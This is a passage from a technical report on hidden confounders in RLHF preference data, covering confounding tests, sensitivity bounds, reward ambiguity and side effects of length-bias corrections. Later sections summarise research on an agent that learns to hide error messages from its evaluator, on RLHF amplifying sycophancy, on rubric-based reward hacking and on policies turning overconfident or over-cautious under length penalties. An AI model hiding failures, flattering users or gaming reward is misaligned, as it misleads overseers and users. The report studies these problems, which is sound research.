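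*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) offers a more sensitive version. In each batch, the method fits one model that predicts warmth and another that predicts approval from warmth, then tests whether the two models' coefficients vary together across batches. A hidden confounder makes them do so because it distorts the second model by an amount that depends on how responses are assigned in that batch.

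Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, also try to measure how strong confounding is. One of their three measures takes the batches in which the processes behind warmth and approval both seem to change, and calculates how closely average warmth and average approval move together across them. In simulations with 10 to 25 variables, 17% to 36% of the pairs that the three measures flagged were not confounded. Increasing the data in each environment from 100 to 500 records hardly reduced these false alarms. They left tests on real datasets to future work.

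Under stronger assumptions, two environments can be enough to recover the effect itself. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, assume that all relationships are linear, that the effect is the same in both environments and that only one thing changes between them. If that change is in the random variation in warmth, and its variance differs between the environments, the effect is

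(E[Y₁T₁] − E[Y₂T₂]) / (E[T₁²] − E[T₂²])

The hidden cause contributes equally to both environments and cancels out. Two batches of annotators would rarely differ in only one way.

### What could go wrong

Karlsson and Krijthe assume that batches differ through independent changes, so how a batch assigns responses must be independent of how its annotators judge them. A manager could easily violate this by giving one team both a warmer model and more lenient instructions. The test would then indicate a hidden cause even if every annotator in the team worked under identical conditions. In that case, comparing warm and plain responses within each batch would remove the bias. The same applies to strain that affects everyone in a batch equally, so the test is most useful for hidden causes that also vary within batches.

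Several other problems could mislead the test:

| Problem | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batches select ratings differently | One vendor discards more approvals of warm responses than another | False alarm |
| The statistical model has the wrong form | Approval rises and then falls with warmth, but the model assumes a straight line | False alarm |
| Nothing relevant changes | Every batch has the same mix of shifts and assigns responses in the same way | Miss |
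| Two kinds of change cancel out | Variation in shifts and variation in assignment have opposite effects on the test | Miss |
| There is too little data | A company has only a few vendors | Miss |

In a linear model with normally distributed variables, the cancellation is exact and the test fails completely if the hidden cause and the assignment of responses have the same ratio of between-batch to within-batch variation. Detection is also difficult when the two ratios are close.

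An alarm means that either there is a hidden confounder or one of the other assumptions has failed. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence against a confounder unless the developer has many batches and has shown that working conditions vary between them. The developer could also include some identical responses in every batch as a negative control, since a change in their ratings can't come from the text. Such a change would show that approval had shifted, but not that the shift was linked to which responses annotators saw.

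### A test for a single environment

A developer whose data all come from one batch can't use these comparisons. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, published a test in January 2026 that needs only one environment. It fits the outcome Y to Z, which combines the feature under study with the recorded common causes, in two ways:

- The first regression minimises the average of (Y − g(Z))².
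- The second minimises the average of ‖Z‖² (Y − g(Z))², which gives more weight to records with large values.

Here g is a curve built from a chosen set of functions, called a kernel basis. If there is no hidden confounder and the basis can express the true relationship, both regressions should give the same curve. A significant difference between their coefficients counts as evidence of confounding. The test also assumes that any hidden cause has an additive effect on the feature and the outcome, that the remaining errors in the outcome are independent of Z, and that the data are not normally distributed.

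Chen and colleagues tested the method on the twin births data, with simulated treatments and outcomes. With 1,000 records per run, it gave no false positives, and it detected confounding more than 95% of the time when the confounding strength was 1 or above on their scale. At a strength of 0.25, the method's AUC was about 0.51, hardly better than guessing. An older test that assumes linear relationships often gave false positives when the relationships were curved.

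The two regressions can agree even when there is a hidden confounder, contrary to their theorem. If the basis is flexible enough, both regressions will estimate the average outcome for each value of Z, whatever positive weights they use and whether or not those averages are confounded. In the night-shift example, both would estimate 66% approval for warm responses and 54% for plain ones, so the test would miss the confounder. The test can work only if the basis can express the true effect but not the confounded averages, and a developer would have to know a lot about the true effect to choose such a basis.

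The simulations are a favourable case because all their relationships were quadratic. The test was more sensitive with a polynomial basis than with a Gaussian one, which is generally more flexible. This fits the objection, but it doesn't prove that flexibility caused the difference in sensitivity.

A search of research papers from 2025 onward found none that used FCI, the tests across environments or the kernel test to look for a hidden confounder in preference data. The closest work it found was Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment on HH-RLHF, in which they set the strength of the confounding themselves.

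## Bounding the effect of a confounder that cannot be measured

Even a reliable test for a hidden confounder would not show how much the confounder had distorted an estimate. A developer who can't measure the confounder can instead calculate the range of effects that fit the data, which statisticians call partial identification. Sensitivity analysis then shows how that range changes with the assumed strength of the confounder.

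### The range without assumptions about the confounder

Suppose nobody recorded whether the careful or the careless model wrote each response in the earlier example. Half the responses are long. Annotators approve 69.2% of the long ones and 54.8% of the short ones. The effect of length is the difference between the approval rate if every response were long and the approval rate if every response were short.

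The data supply only half of each figure. Nobody knows how annotators would have judged the short responses if they had been long, so that approval rate could be anything from 0 to 1:

All long: 0.5 × 0.692 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.346 to 0.846

All short: 0.5 × 0.548 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.274 to 0.774

The effect of length therefore lies between 0.346 − 0.774 = −0.428 and 0.846 − 0.274 = +0.572. These are Charles Manski's no-assumption bounds.

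For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of this range is always 1. If a share p of the responses is long, the unknown part of the all-long figure has weight 1 − p and the unknown part of the all-short figure has weight p, and these weights add to 1. So more data of the same kind can't narrow the range. The range also always includes zero, because no response appears at both lengths, so each might have received the same verdict either way. Manski's bounds can rule out very large effects, such as a 60-point increase here, but they can never show that a feature has an effect.

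### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

To get a narrower range, an analyst has to assume something about the hidden cause. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly the cause can influence which responses are long. Among responses with the same recorded features, knowing the hidden cause may change the odds that a response is long by at most a factor L:

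1/L ≤ (odds of being long, given the hidden cause) / (odds of being long without knowing it) ≤ L

If L is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, use Bayes' theorem to turn this into a limit on the unseen outcomes. Annotators disapprove of 30.8% of the long responses. If the short responses had been long, annotators would have disapproved of at most L × 30.8% of them. They actually disapprove of 45.2% of the short responses, so length might make no difference to these responses if

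L = (1 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.452 / 0.308 ≈ 1.47

The same value works for the long responses. If they had been short, annotators would have disapproved of at least 45.2% / L of them, which at this L is the 30.8% they disapprove of now. The lower bound on the effect therefore reaches zero at L ≈ 1.47. Other values of L give these ranges:

| Largest allowed factor L | Effect of length on approval (points) |
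|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 |
| 1.2 | 7.6 to 21.5 |
| 1.47 | 0 to 28.0 |
| 2 | −12.3 to 35.8 |
| 4 | −28.5 to 46.5 |
| No limit | −42.8 to 57.2 |

The odds that a response is long are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for the careful model, and 1 to 4 for the careless one. Both models' odds differ from the overall odds by a factor of 4, so the true hidden cause has an L of 4, which is greater than 1.47.

A factor of 1.47 would be enough only for a hidden cause that predicted every approval verdict perfectly. Such a cause could explain the whole association if 55.8% of the approved responses and 40.5% of the disapproved ones were long, which puts the odds of a disapproved response being long at 1 to 1.47. The source model predicts approval much less well but compensates with a stronger influence on length. An analyst who correctly guessed that L was 4 would get a range that includes the true effect of zero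 but is too wide to be of much use.

The true effect can lie anywhere in the range. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data can't show which values in the range are more likely, so any ranking of them comes entirely from prior assumptions. At L = 1.47, for example, the middle of the range is 14 points, but the true effect is at the edge.

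### How to judge the break-even value

A break-even value of 1.47 means that the association is fragile, because a hidden cause would only have to move the chance that a response is long from 50% to about 60% or 40%. But this doesn't show that such a cause exists. The example with hurried annotators, in which length really does raise approval, has the same approval rates and so the same break-even value. A high value wouldn't rule out a confounder either, because the hidden cause could be even stronger.

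One way to judge whether 1.47 is large is to compare it with the effects of variables that the dataset records. Suppose the toy dataset recorded whether each response was correct. In it, 58.6% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones are long. Being incorrect changes the odds of being long by a factor of 2.33, so a hidden cause weaker than correctness could explain the association. This comparison is only a guide, because hidden causes may not resemble recorded ones.

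Some published associations allow a rough version of this calculation. In Movva and colleagues' results for LMArena, responses with more Markdown win 59.5% of comparisons at equal length, which gives a break-even value of about 1.47 (59.5 / 40.5). Refusals win 34.5%, which gives about 1.90 (65.5 / 34.5). For the sustainability feature in Community Alignment, the break-even value is about 2.0. The suspected hidden cause there is which human value the model built its answer around, and this could easily change the odds of mentioning sustainability by much more than a factor of 2. The check therefore doesn't rule out the suspected cause, but it can't confirm it either.

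A single L for every response may also be unrealistic. Cui and Li (2025), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, give the example of people who are almost certain to smoke because of peer pressure. Similarly, an unrecorded instruction to write an essay would make a long response almost certain. An L large enough to cover those few responses would make the bounds too wide to be useful for the rest. Cui and Li's version applies the limit to most of the data and allows any degree of confounding in a chosen share of it.

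Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, warn that bounds which include zero at a small L indicate fragility only if they are sharp, meaning as narrow as the data and assumptions allow. They show that a popular earlier method can give ranges that are too wide by an arbitrarily large factor. In one of their examples, with L = 2, the sharp range for an average outcome is −0.27 to 0.27, while the older method's range is at least three times as wide if a recorded variable that affects the outcome has a variance of 8. The ranges in the table above are sharp, because Dorn and Guo prove that subtracting the extreme values for "all short" from those for "all long" gives the narrowest possible range for the effect.

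### What narrows the range

An analyst can narrow Manski's range by assuming the direction of the effect. If making a response longer never reduces its approval, the effect can't be negative, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 57.2 points. A second assumption, about the hidden cause, is that the responses that happen to be long would win at least as much approval as the others if all responses had the same length. The effect is then at most the observed difference, and the two assumptions together give a range of 0 to 14.4 points. Both are true in the toy example, but the first is risky in general. When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened responses, people preferred the longer version only about a third of the time.

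An instrument can narrow the range without any assumption about direction. Suppose a developer applies a tight word limit to a random half of the prompts, and the limit makes every response short by removing only padding. Approval in the toy example stays at 62% in both halves. The all-short figure is therefore 62%, and the effect of length must lie between 34.6 − 62 = −27.4 and 84.6 − 62 = +22.6 points. The experiment also shows that the average effect is exactly zero for responses that would have been long without the limit. It does not show how annotators would react to padding in the naturally short ones.

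Recording more about the responses also helps. If the toy dataset included correctness, the range at L = 1.2 would be −3.6 to 3.7 points instead of 7.6 to 21.5. It would be about half as wide because correctness predicts approval, and centred near zero because correctness accounts for the association between length and approval. Dorn and Guo note that if the recorded variables predicted the outcome perfectly, the effect would be known exactly, however large L was.

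### AI labellers that share errors

Developers often give labeling work, such as judging correctness, to several AI models and count their votes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies what can be inferred from these votes about the share of items that truly have some property. It allows the models' errors to be related in any way, since models share training data and methods.

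Without further information, the panel's votes place no limits on the share of responses that are correct. Suppose three models unanimously call 60% of responses correct and the rest incorrect. They might be right every time, or they might all be reacting to a confident tone that has nothing to do with correctness, in which case the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding models doesn't help if they could all share the same error. Assuming that correct responses get at least as many positive votes on average as incorrect ones doesn't help either, because the votes could still be unrelated to correctness.

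Validated labels do help. Let m be the share of items that a model marks as positive. If a check against expert labels shows that the model catches at least a share a of the true positives and clears at least a share b of the true negatives, the true share θ satisfies

(m + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ m / a

Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 texts, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 marked 56.2% as toxic, with a = 0.795 and b = 0.871, which gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 were less accurate and did not narrow the range further. When the researchers kept only the number of votes for each text and used the models' average accuracy, the range widened to 34.8% to 73.1%. A vote count does not show which models agreed. For example, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo voted "toxic" on 25% of the texts, and only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did so on 1%, but both patterns count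 as two votes.

Much of the remaining width comes from treating the accuracies as minimums. If GPT-4's accuracies were exactly 0.795 and 0.871, a standard correction would give

(0.562 + 0.871 − 1) / (0.795 + 0.871 − 1) = 65%

The correction is bound to work in this test because the accuracies come from the same 1,000 texts. A model's accuracy may differ on new texts, so a range is safer. Chen and colleagues account for sampling error in the accuracies by using lower confidence limits, which widens GPT-4's range to 46.8–74.4%.

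The method also extends to regressions in which the true label is an explanatory variable. A developer could use this to bound how strongly approval is associated with true correctness when only AI models have labelled correctness. A hidden cause could still confound that association.

### Bounding how well a new policy would do

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) is a precedent for using these bounds to judge a whole policy. Kallus and Zhou start from records of decisions made under an earlier policy, such as doctors' choices of treatment. An unrecorded variable, such as a patient's socioeconomic status, may have affected both the decisions and what happened next. Kallus and Zhou use the marginal sensitivity model to find the best and worst values that a new policy could have, given the records and a limit on the confounder's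 influence.

The toy dataset allows a simple version with one decision per prompt. In it, a new policy writes the same responses as the old one but makes them all long. Its approval rate, estimated from the records, is 69.2%. At L = 1.47, the bounds are 62.0% and 74.1%, and the true rate is 62.0%. From the lower bound, a developer could tell that the new policy might do no better than the old one, which already gets 62%.

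Problems with many steps are much harder, because small uncertainties about each decision can build up. Kallus and Zhou therefore assume that earlier actions don't influence the confounder. A patient's lifelong circumstances may satisfy this assumption, but a chatbot user's mood would not if earlier replies had affected it. Even with this assumption, finding the exact bounds is a difficult optimisation problem, so Kallus and Zhou develop an approximate method and demonstrate it on a simulated grid world.

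Their work also assumes that the reward is known and depends only on what the records contain. In RLHF, the reward is learned from choices that may be confounded. A single search found no papers that bound the effect of a hidden confounder in a real preference dataset or reward model, but it could have missed some.

### When many reward functions fit the same choices

Reward learning researchers also use the term "partial identification" for a different problem, which can arise without any confounder. Several reward functions may predict the same choices, so even unlimited data can't show which one is right.

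Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Choices between answers to a prompt can't determine the absolute level of the answers' scores, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also note, but that level doesn't affect how the answers compare.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general rule for telling harmless ambiguity from harmful. Let f(R) be the data that reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every R′,

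f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

where R is the true reward function.

Inconsistent annotators can be more informative than consistent ones. If an annotator always prefers answer A to B and B to C, rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C fit these choices, but so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time earns an average reward of 5, which is worse than always giving B under the first set of rewards and better under the second. If the annotator instead made mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the frequency of the mistakes would reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

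This result depends on annotators following the assumed formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour rarely matches such assumptions perfectly. A hidden confounder that changes how people choose would be one such mismatch, and their analysis doesn't cover it.

The ambiguity is more dangerous when annotators see only part of what an AI system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software while a person judges it from a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the person is too trusting, ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to hide failures, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If the person is too suspicious of a short log, the agent may learn to prove that it did the work by producing a long log that the person would rather not read. They call this overjustification.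 They prove that a policy learned by ordinary RLHF in this setting must show at least one of these faults if it is not truly optimal and no truly optimal policy looks best to the person.

A developer might hope to avoid both by modelling what the person believes on seeing each log. This does not always work. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command, so the person's choices depend only on an average of the two cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent used the command. True rewards of 5 without it and 1 with it give an average of

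0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

But rewards of 4 and 10 also average 4.6. They predict the same choices and would encourage the agent to hide errors.

In other cases, the choices contain enough information. In Lang and colleagues' overjustification example, the person's choices and beliefs together determine the value of every outcome, apart from a constant. The researchers simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy. Modelling the person's beliefs fixed three of them, but the fourth still failed because of the remaining ambiguity. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too. The simulations also gave the learner the person's exact beliefs, which a real developer would have to estimate.

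The learner can also lack information. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the conversation has a hidden state that the reward model must infer from the history. A reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish two situations that look the same now but have different histories. Using the history can fix this, but the benefit depends on how accurately the learner estimates the hidden state.

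Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest measuring how much harm the ambiguity could do, instead of only asking whether it is harmless. Their method considers every reward function that fits the feedback and makes the choice whose worst possible error is smallest. In one simulation, the task was to estimate how strongly a person preferred one driving policy to another. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with values from −0.62 to 1.02. The method's estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, and the true value was 0.39. The estimate could have been wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward function that fitted the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

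The midpoint of Manski's range minimizes the largest possible error, but it isn't the most likely value. For the effect of length, the midpoint is 7.2 points, and the true effect could be up to 50 points higher or lower.

### Bounds or a new experiment

For most questions about length, an experiment is better than a bound. Suppose a developer pads a randomly chosen half of a set of responses, trims the other half, and collects 1,000 new ratings. The experiment would estimate the effect of length on approval to within about 6 points in either direction, with 95% confidence. Even with unlimited old ratings, the bound would span 100 points without assumptions, or 28 points if the developer could be sure that L was at most 1.47.

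The rewrites may change more than length, but the developer can read them and set a bound on how much the other changes could shift approval. If that bound is 3 points, the developer can widen the estimate by 3 points on each side and still have a much narrower range than the old ratings allow.

There is even less reason to use bounds to find out what a reward model rewards, since the model can score both versions of every response.

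Bounds are more useful when nobody can repeat the judgements, as with old upvotes from users who have left a site, or when a rewriter can't isolate the feature, as with correctness. They are also very quick to calculate, so a developer with dozens of suspicious associations could find the break-even value of each and compare it with the strength of plausible hidden causes. The best candidates for an experiment would be the associations that a modest hidden cause could explain and that would do the most harm if they misled the reward model.

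## What happens when a length bias is penalised

Developers who suspect that a reward model over-rewards length often penalise the policy for every extra word without asking why the bias exists. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such a penalty can shorten responses as intended but leave the policy less accurate. They argue that training then pushes the policy towards another feature that the reward model over-rewards.

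### Shorter responses and more confident answers

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against the same Skywork reward model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had searched for biases. The policy's reward was

Skywork score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

where a token is a word or part of a word. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed. They then asked every policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, to which it gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

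| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of correct answers that became wrong when the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The four policies trained without the penalty had the same reward model, prompts and 600 training steps as the others, but their confidence and accuracy hardly changed, so RLHF alone doesn't explain the overconfidence. Because Lamparth and colleagues chose λ themselves, the differences between settings are effects of the penalty, whatever hidden causes shaped the reward model's training data.

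It is less clear how the penalty caused this harm. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the reward model favoured confidence in these responses, and they did not count refusals, which would also lower accuracy. A penalty of 4 returned responses to roughly their length before training with no clear loss of accuracy, so the harm may begin only when the penalty makes responses shorter than that. Results also varied a lot between seeds, and the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

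Still, the proposed explanation is plausible. Reward models give hedged answers lower scores, but hedges also add words, so a bias towards length offsets part of the loss. A length penalty removes that offset, so dropping a hedge both shortens the answer and raises its score. Other models may respond differently. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which policies trained with a similar penalty drifted into over-cautious refusals, which is almost the opposite of dropping hedges. However, nobody compared those refusals with the refusals of a policy trained without the penalty.

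### Why training moves several features at once

A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gives the general mechanism. Let g be any measurable feature of a response. If training is gentle, the average of g changes by about

Cov(g, r) / τ

where the covariance is between the feature and the reward r among the reference model's own responses to a prompt. (For stronger training, the exact version uses e^(r/τ) in place of r.) Training therefore raises any feature that tends to accompany high reward, even one that has no effect on the score.

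Suppose the reward is length + confidence, with each feature measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. Longer responses hedge more, so let the two features have a correlation of −0.5, and let τ be 1. If the features are normally distributed, the formula is exact:

| Reward | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length + confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
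| Confidence only | −0.5 | +1 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both rows, but confidence rises twice as much when the reward for length is removed, because the reward for length had been limiting the increase.

### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues derived the formula to study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Under gentle training, sycophancy on a prompt rises if responses that agree with the false belief have a higher average reward than responses that correct it.

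They trace that difference in reward to annotators' choices between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference depends on the average log-odds that they choose agreement, so a majority for agreement isn't enough to make the reward model favour it. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is devastating. The average is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model will favour correction.

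To test whether real reward models prefer responses that agree with the user or correct them, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to correct the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

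The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others. They had measured those scores on responses from a different language model, so the scores predicted how a new model's responses would change, though the result is not very surprising.

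Annotators may favour agreement because they like supportive answers. Alternatively, someone who writes a prompt and then rates the responses may bring the same false belief to both tasks. The belief would then be a hidden common cause of the prompt's slant and the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that data collected this way produce more sycophantic policies than data for which different people write the prompts and rate the responses. Comparing the two would test for this confounder, but they have not done so.

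They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it:

τ × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) over agreeing and correcting responses. They did not test this penalty. Its guarantee covers agreement alone, and by their own formula it would also shift any feature that accompanies agreement.

### What a projection removes

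Instead of charging the policy, a developer can correct the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues analyse a general version called a projection. The developer lists features φ₁ to φ_K and fits the scores of a fixed set of test responses by linear regression:

r = g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K + remainder

To correct for feature i, the developer subtracts its term:

r_new = r − g_iφ_i

A new regression on the same responses would give feature i a coefficient of zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged.

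The coefficient g_i describes an association in the test responses, which need not be a causal effect. Let quality q and length ℓ both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and let length be the only feature on the list. A reward model that scores quality alone, r = q, has a coefficient of 0.5 on length. The projection turns it into

r_new = q − 0.5ℓ

The new score is uncorrelated with length, but padding a response now lowers it, which it did not do before. If a reward model had used q − 0.5ℓ from the start, the projection would have left it unchanged. Training for invariance by equalising average scores can cause the same problem. Rewriting responses so that only their length changes would reveal the penalty in each of these cases.

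Listing both features corrects the coefficients in this example, but the policy can still shift. In the earlier table, confidence rose even though the correction removed exactly the reward model's dependence on length.

### Four outcomes with identical test scores

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the trained policy:

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
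|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They count the penalty of 8 as substitution, with TriviaQA accuracy standing in for true reward and confidence as the other spurious feature.

Their impossibility theorem covers scores computed only on a fixed test distribution, such as benchmark accuracy. No such score can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response.

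The proof constructs four cases. In each one the true reward is correctness, the reward model scores length + confidence + correctness, and a projection removes length. (The proof leaves its features unnamed.) The test responses are the same in all four cases, so every test score is too. Only the reference model differs. With τ = 1, removing the reward for length changes each other feature by minus its correlation with length in the reference model's responses:

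| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the published proof, the correlation with confidence is positive in the middle two rows, so confidence falls there. This still counts as substitution, because the definition includes any change, even a welcome one. This report reverses the sign so that the example fits the name "substitution" better, which doesn't affect the argument.

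The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that test scores are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. The proof also applies only when the test responses have a different distribution from the reference model's. A developer who tests on the reference model's responses and knows τ can weight each response by e^(r/τ) to estimate what training will do. That estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the reference model hardly ever writes.

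A second theorem gives a sufficient condition for identifying the outcome. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compares their true reward and their averages on every listed spurious feature. The theorem is nearly true by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes. However, true reward is usually unavailable, and optimisation pressure can shift unnoticed to a feature missing from the list. If the researchers had tracked only length, MMLU and sycophancy, the penalty of 8 would have looked harmless. They accept that even a thorough check can establish only "no substitution within the measured panel."

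### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test. Another 12 reported that the trained policy improved but did not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the policy's true reward changed. None of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence.

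For the re-test, the researchers applied two length corrections to five reward models and used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. One correction, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. Within individual prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

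The correlation pooled across prompts can mislead because some prompts call for longer answers and also get higher scores. Best-of-64 selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects its choices. After calibration, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses within a prompt. The calibrated model's choices beat the uncalibrated model's slightly less than half the time for two reward models and slightly more than half the time for two others. On maths problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

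The other method, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long responses from short ones. It won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models but only 46.2% for the fifth. Three of the five researchers had helped develop this method, and they did not tune the calibration for each reward model, so the comparison may favour their own method. They also did not measure other spurious features, so they cannot tell whether substitution or overcorrection caused the failures.

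### What "spurious" means when a cause is hidden

The classification depends on which features count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues use a statistical definition, under which a feature is spurious if it doesn't help predict the true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. The causal definition instead requires that the feature have no direct effect on the true reward.

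In an appendix, they say that the two definitions agree if the features and the true reward have no unobserved common causes, each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, and no effects happen to cancel out.

The case of the careful and careless models violates the first condition. Length is causally spurious in this case, but the statistical definition classifies it as relevant unless the source model is recorded. A correction for some other feature could then increase length without anyone counting this as substitution. The framework therefore can't detect a hidden confounder, and can miss a failure because of one. In practice, a developer who corrects for length has already decided that length is spurious.

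### Can training expose a confounded proxy?

Training a policy against a reward model often pushes a feature such as length well beyond its usual range. If length and quality are linked only through a shared cause, the link may no longer hold there, and the reward will rise while quality stalls. This gap is evidence that the reward model rewards something other than quality, but only indirect evidence of a confounder, because the same gap would appear if annotators simply liked padding. New ratings of the trained policy's responses could help distinguish these explanations, but they could not isolate the effect of length, because training changes many features at once.

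A confounded proxy can also pass this test. Suppose a reference model imitates the mixture of careful and careless responses, and a reward model scores long responses 1 and short ones 0. With τ = 1, the ideal policy writes long responses 73% of the time instead of 50%. If 82% of its long responses and 58% of its short ones are still correct, its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75.5%. Removing the reward for length would undo this gain, and a developer could wrongly conclude that length improves responses. The proxy fails only when training teaches the policy to pad its responses, which breaks the link between length and careful work.

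A proxy's link with quality may also affect how soon training exploits it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on scores from an AI judge that followed a written rubric. They added 0.5 to the score whenever a response showed a chosen bias, such as self-praise. Because they also knew the score without this bonus, they could tell when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

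For each bias, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the biased behaviour was more common in successful responses than in failures.

| Task | Bias | Odds ratio with success | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Required format | 0.86 | 301 |
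| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, exploitation began earlier for biases with higher odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a behaviour along with the successful responses in which it appears. The pattern doesn't fully hold across tasks, since the bias with the highest ratio was only the third to be exploited. Two further runs showed no exploitation, perhaps because the policy rarely produced the behaviour by chance. This could also explain some of the late starts in the table.

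A confounded proxy should have a ratio well above 1, because it shares a cause with quality. None of these biases had a ratio close to that, so the experiment mainly suggests that training is slow to exploit behaviours that accompany failure.
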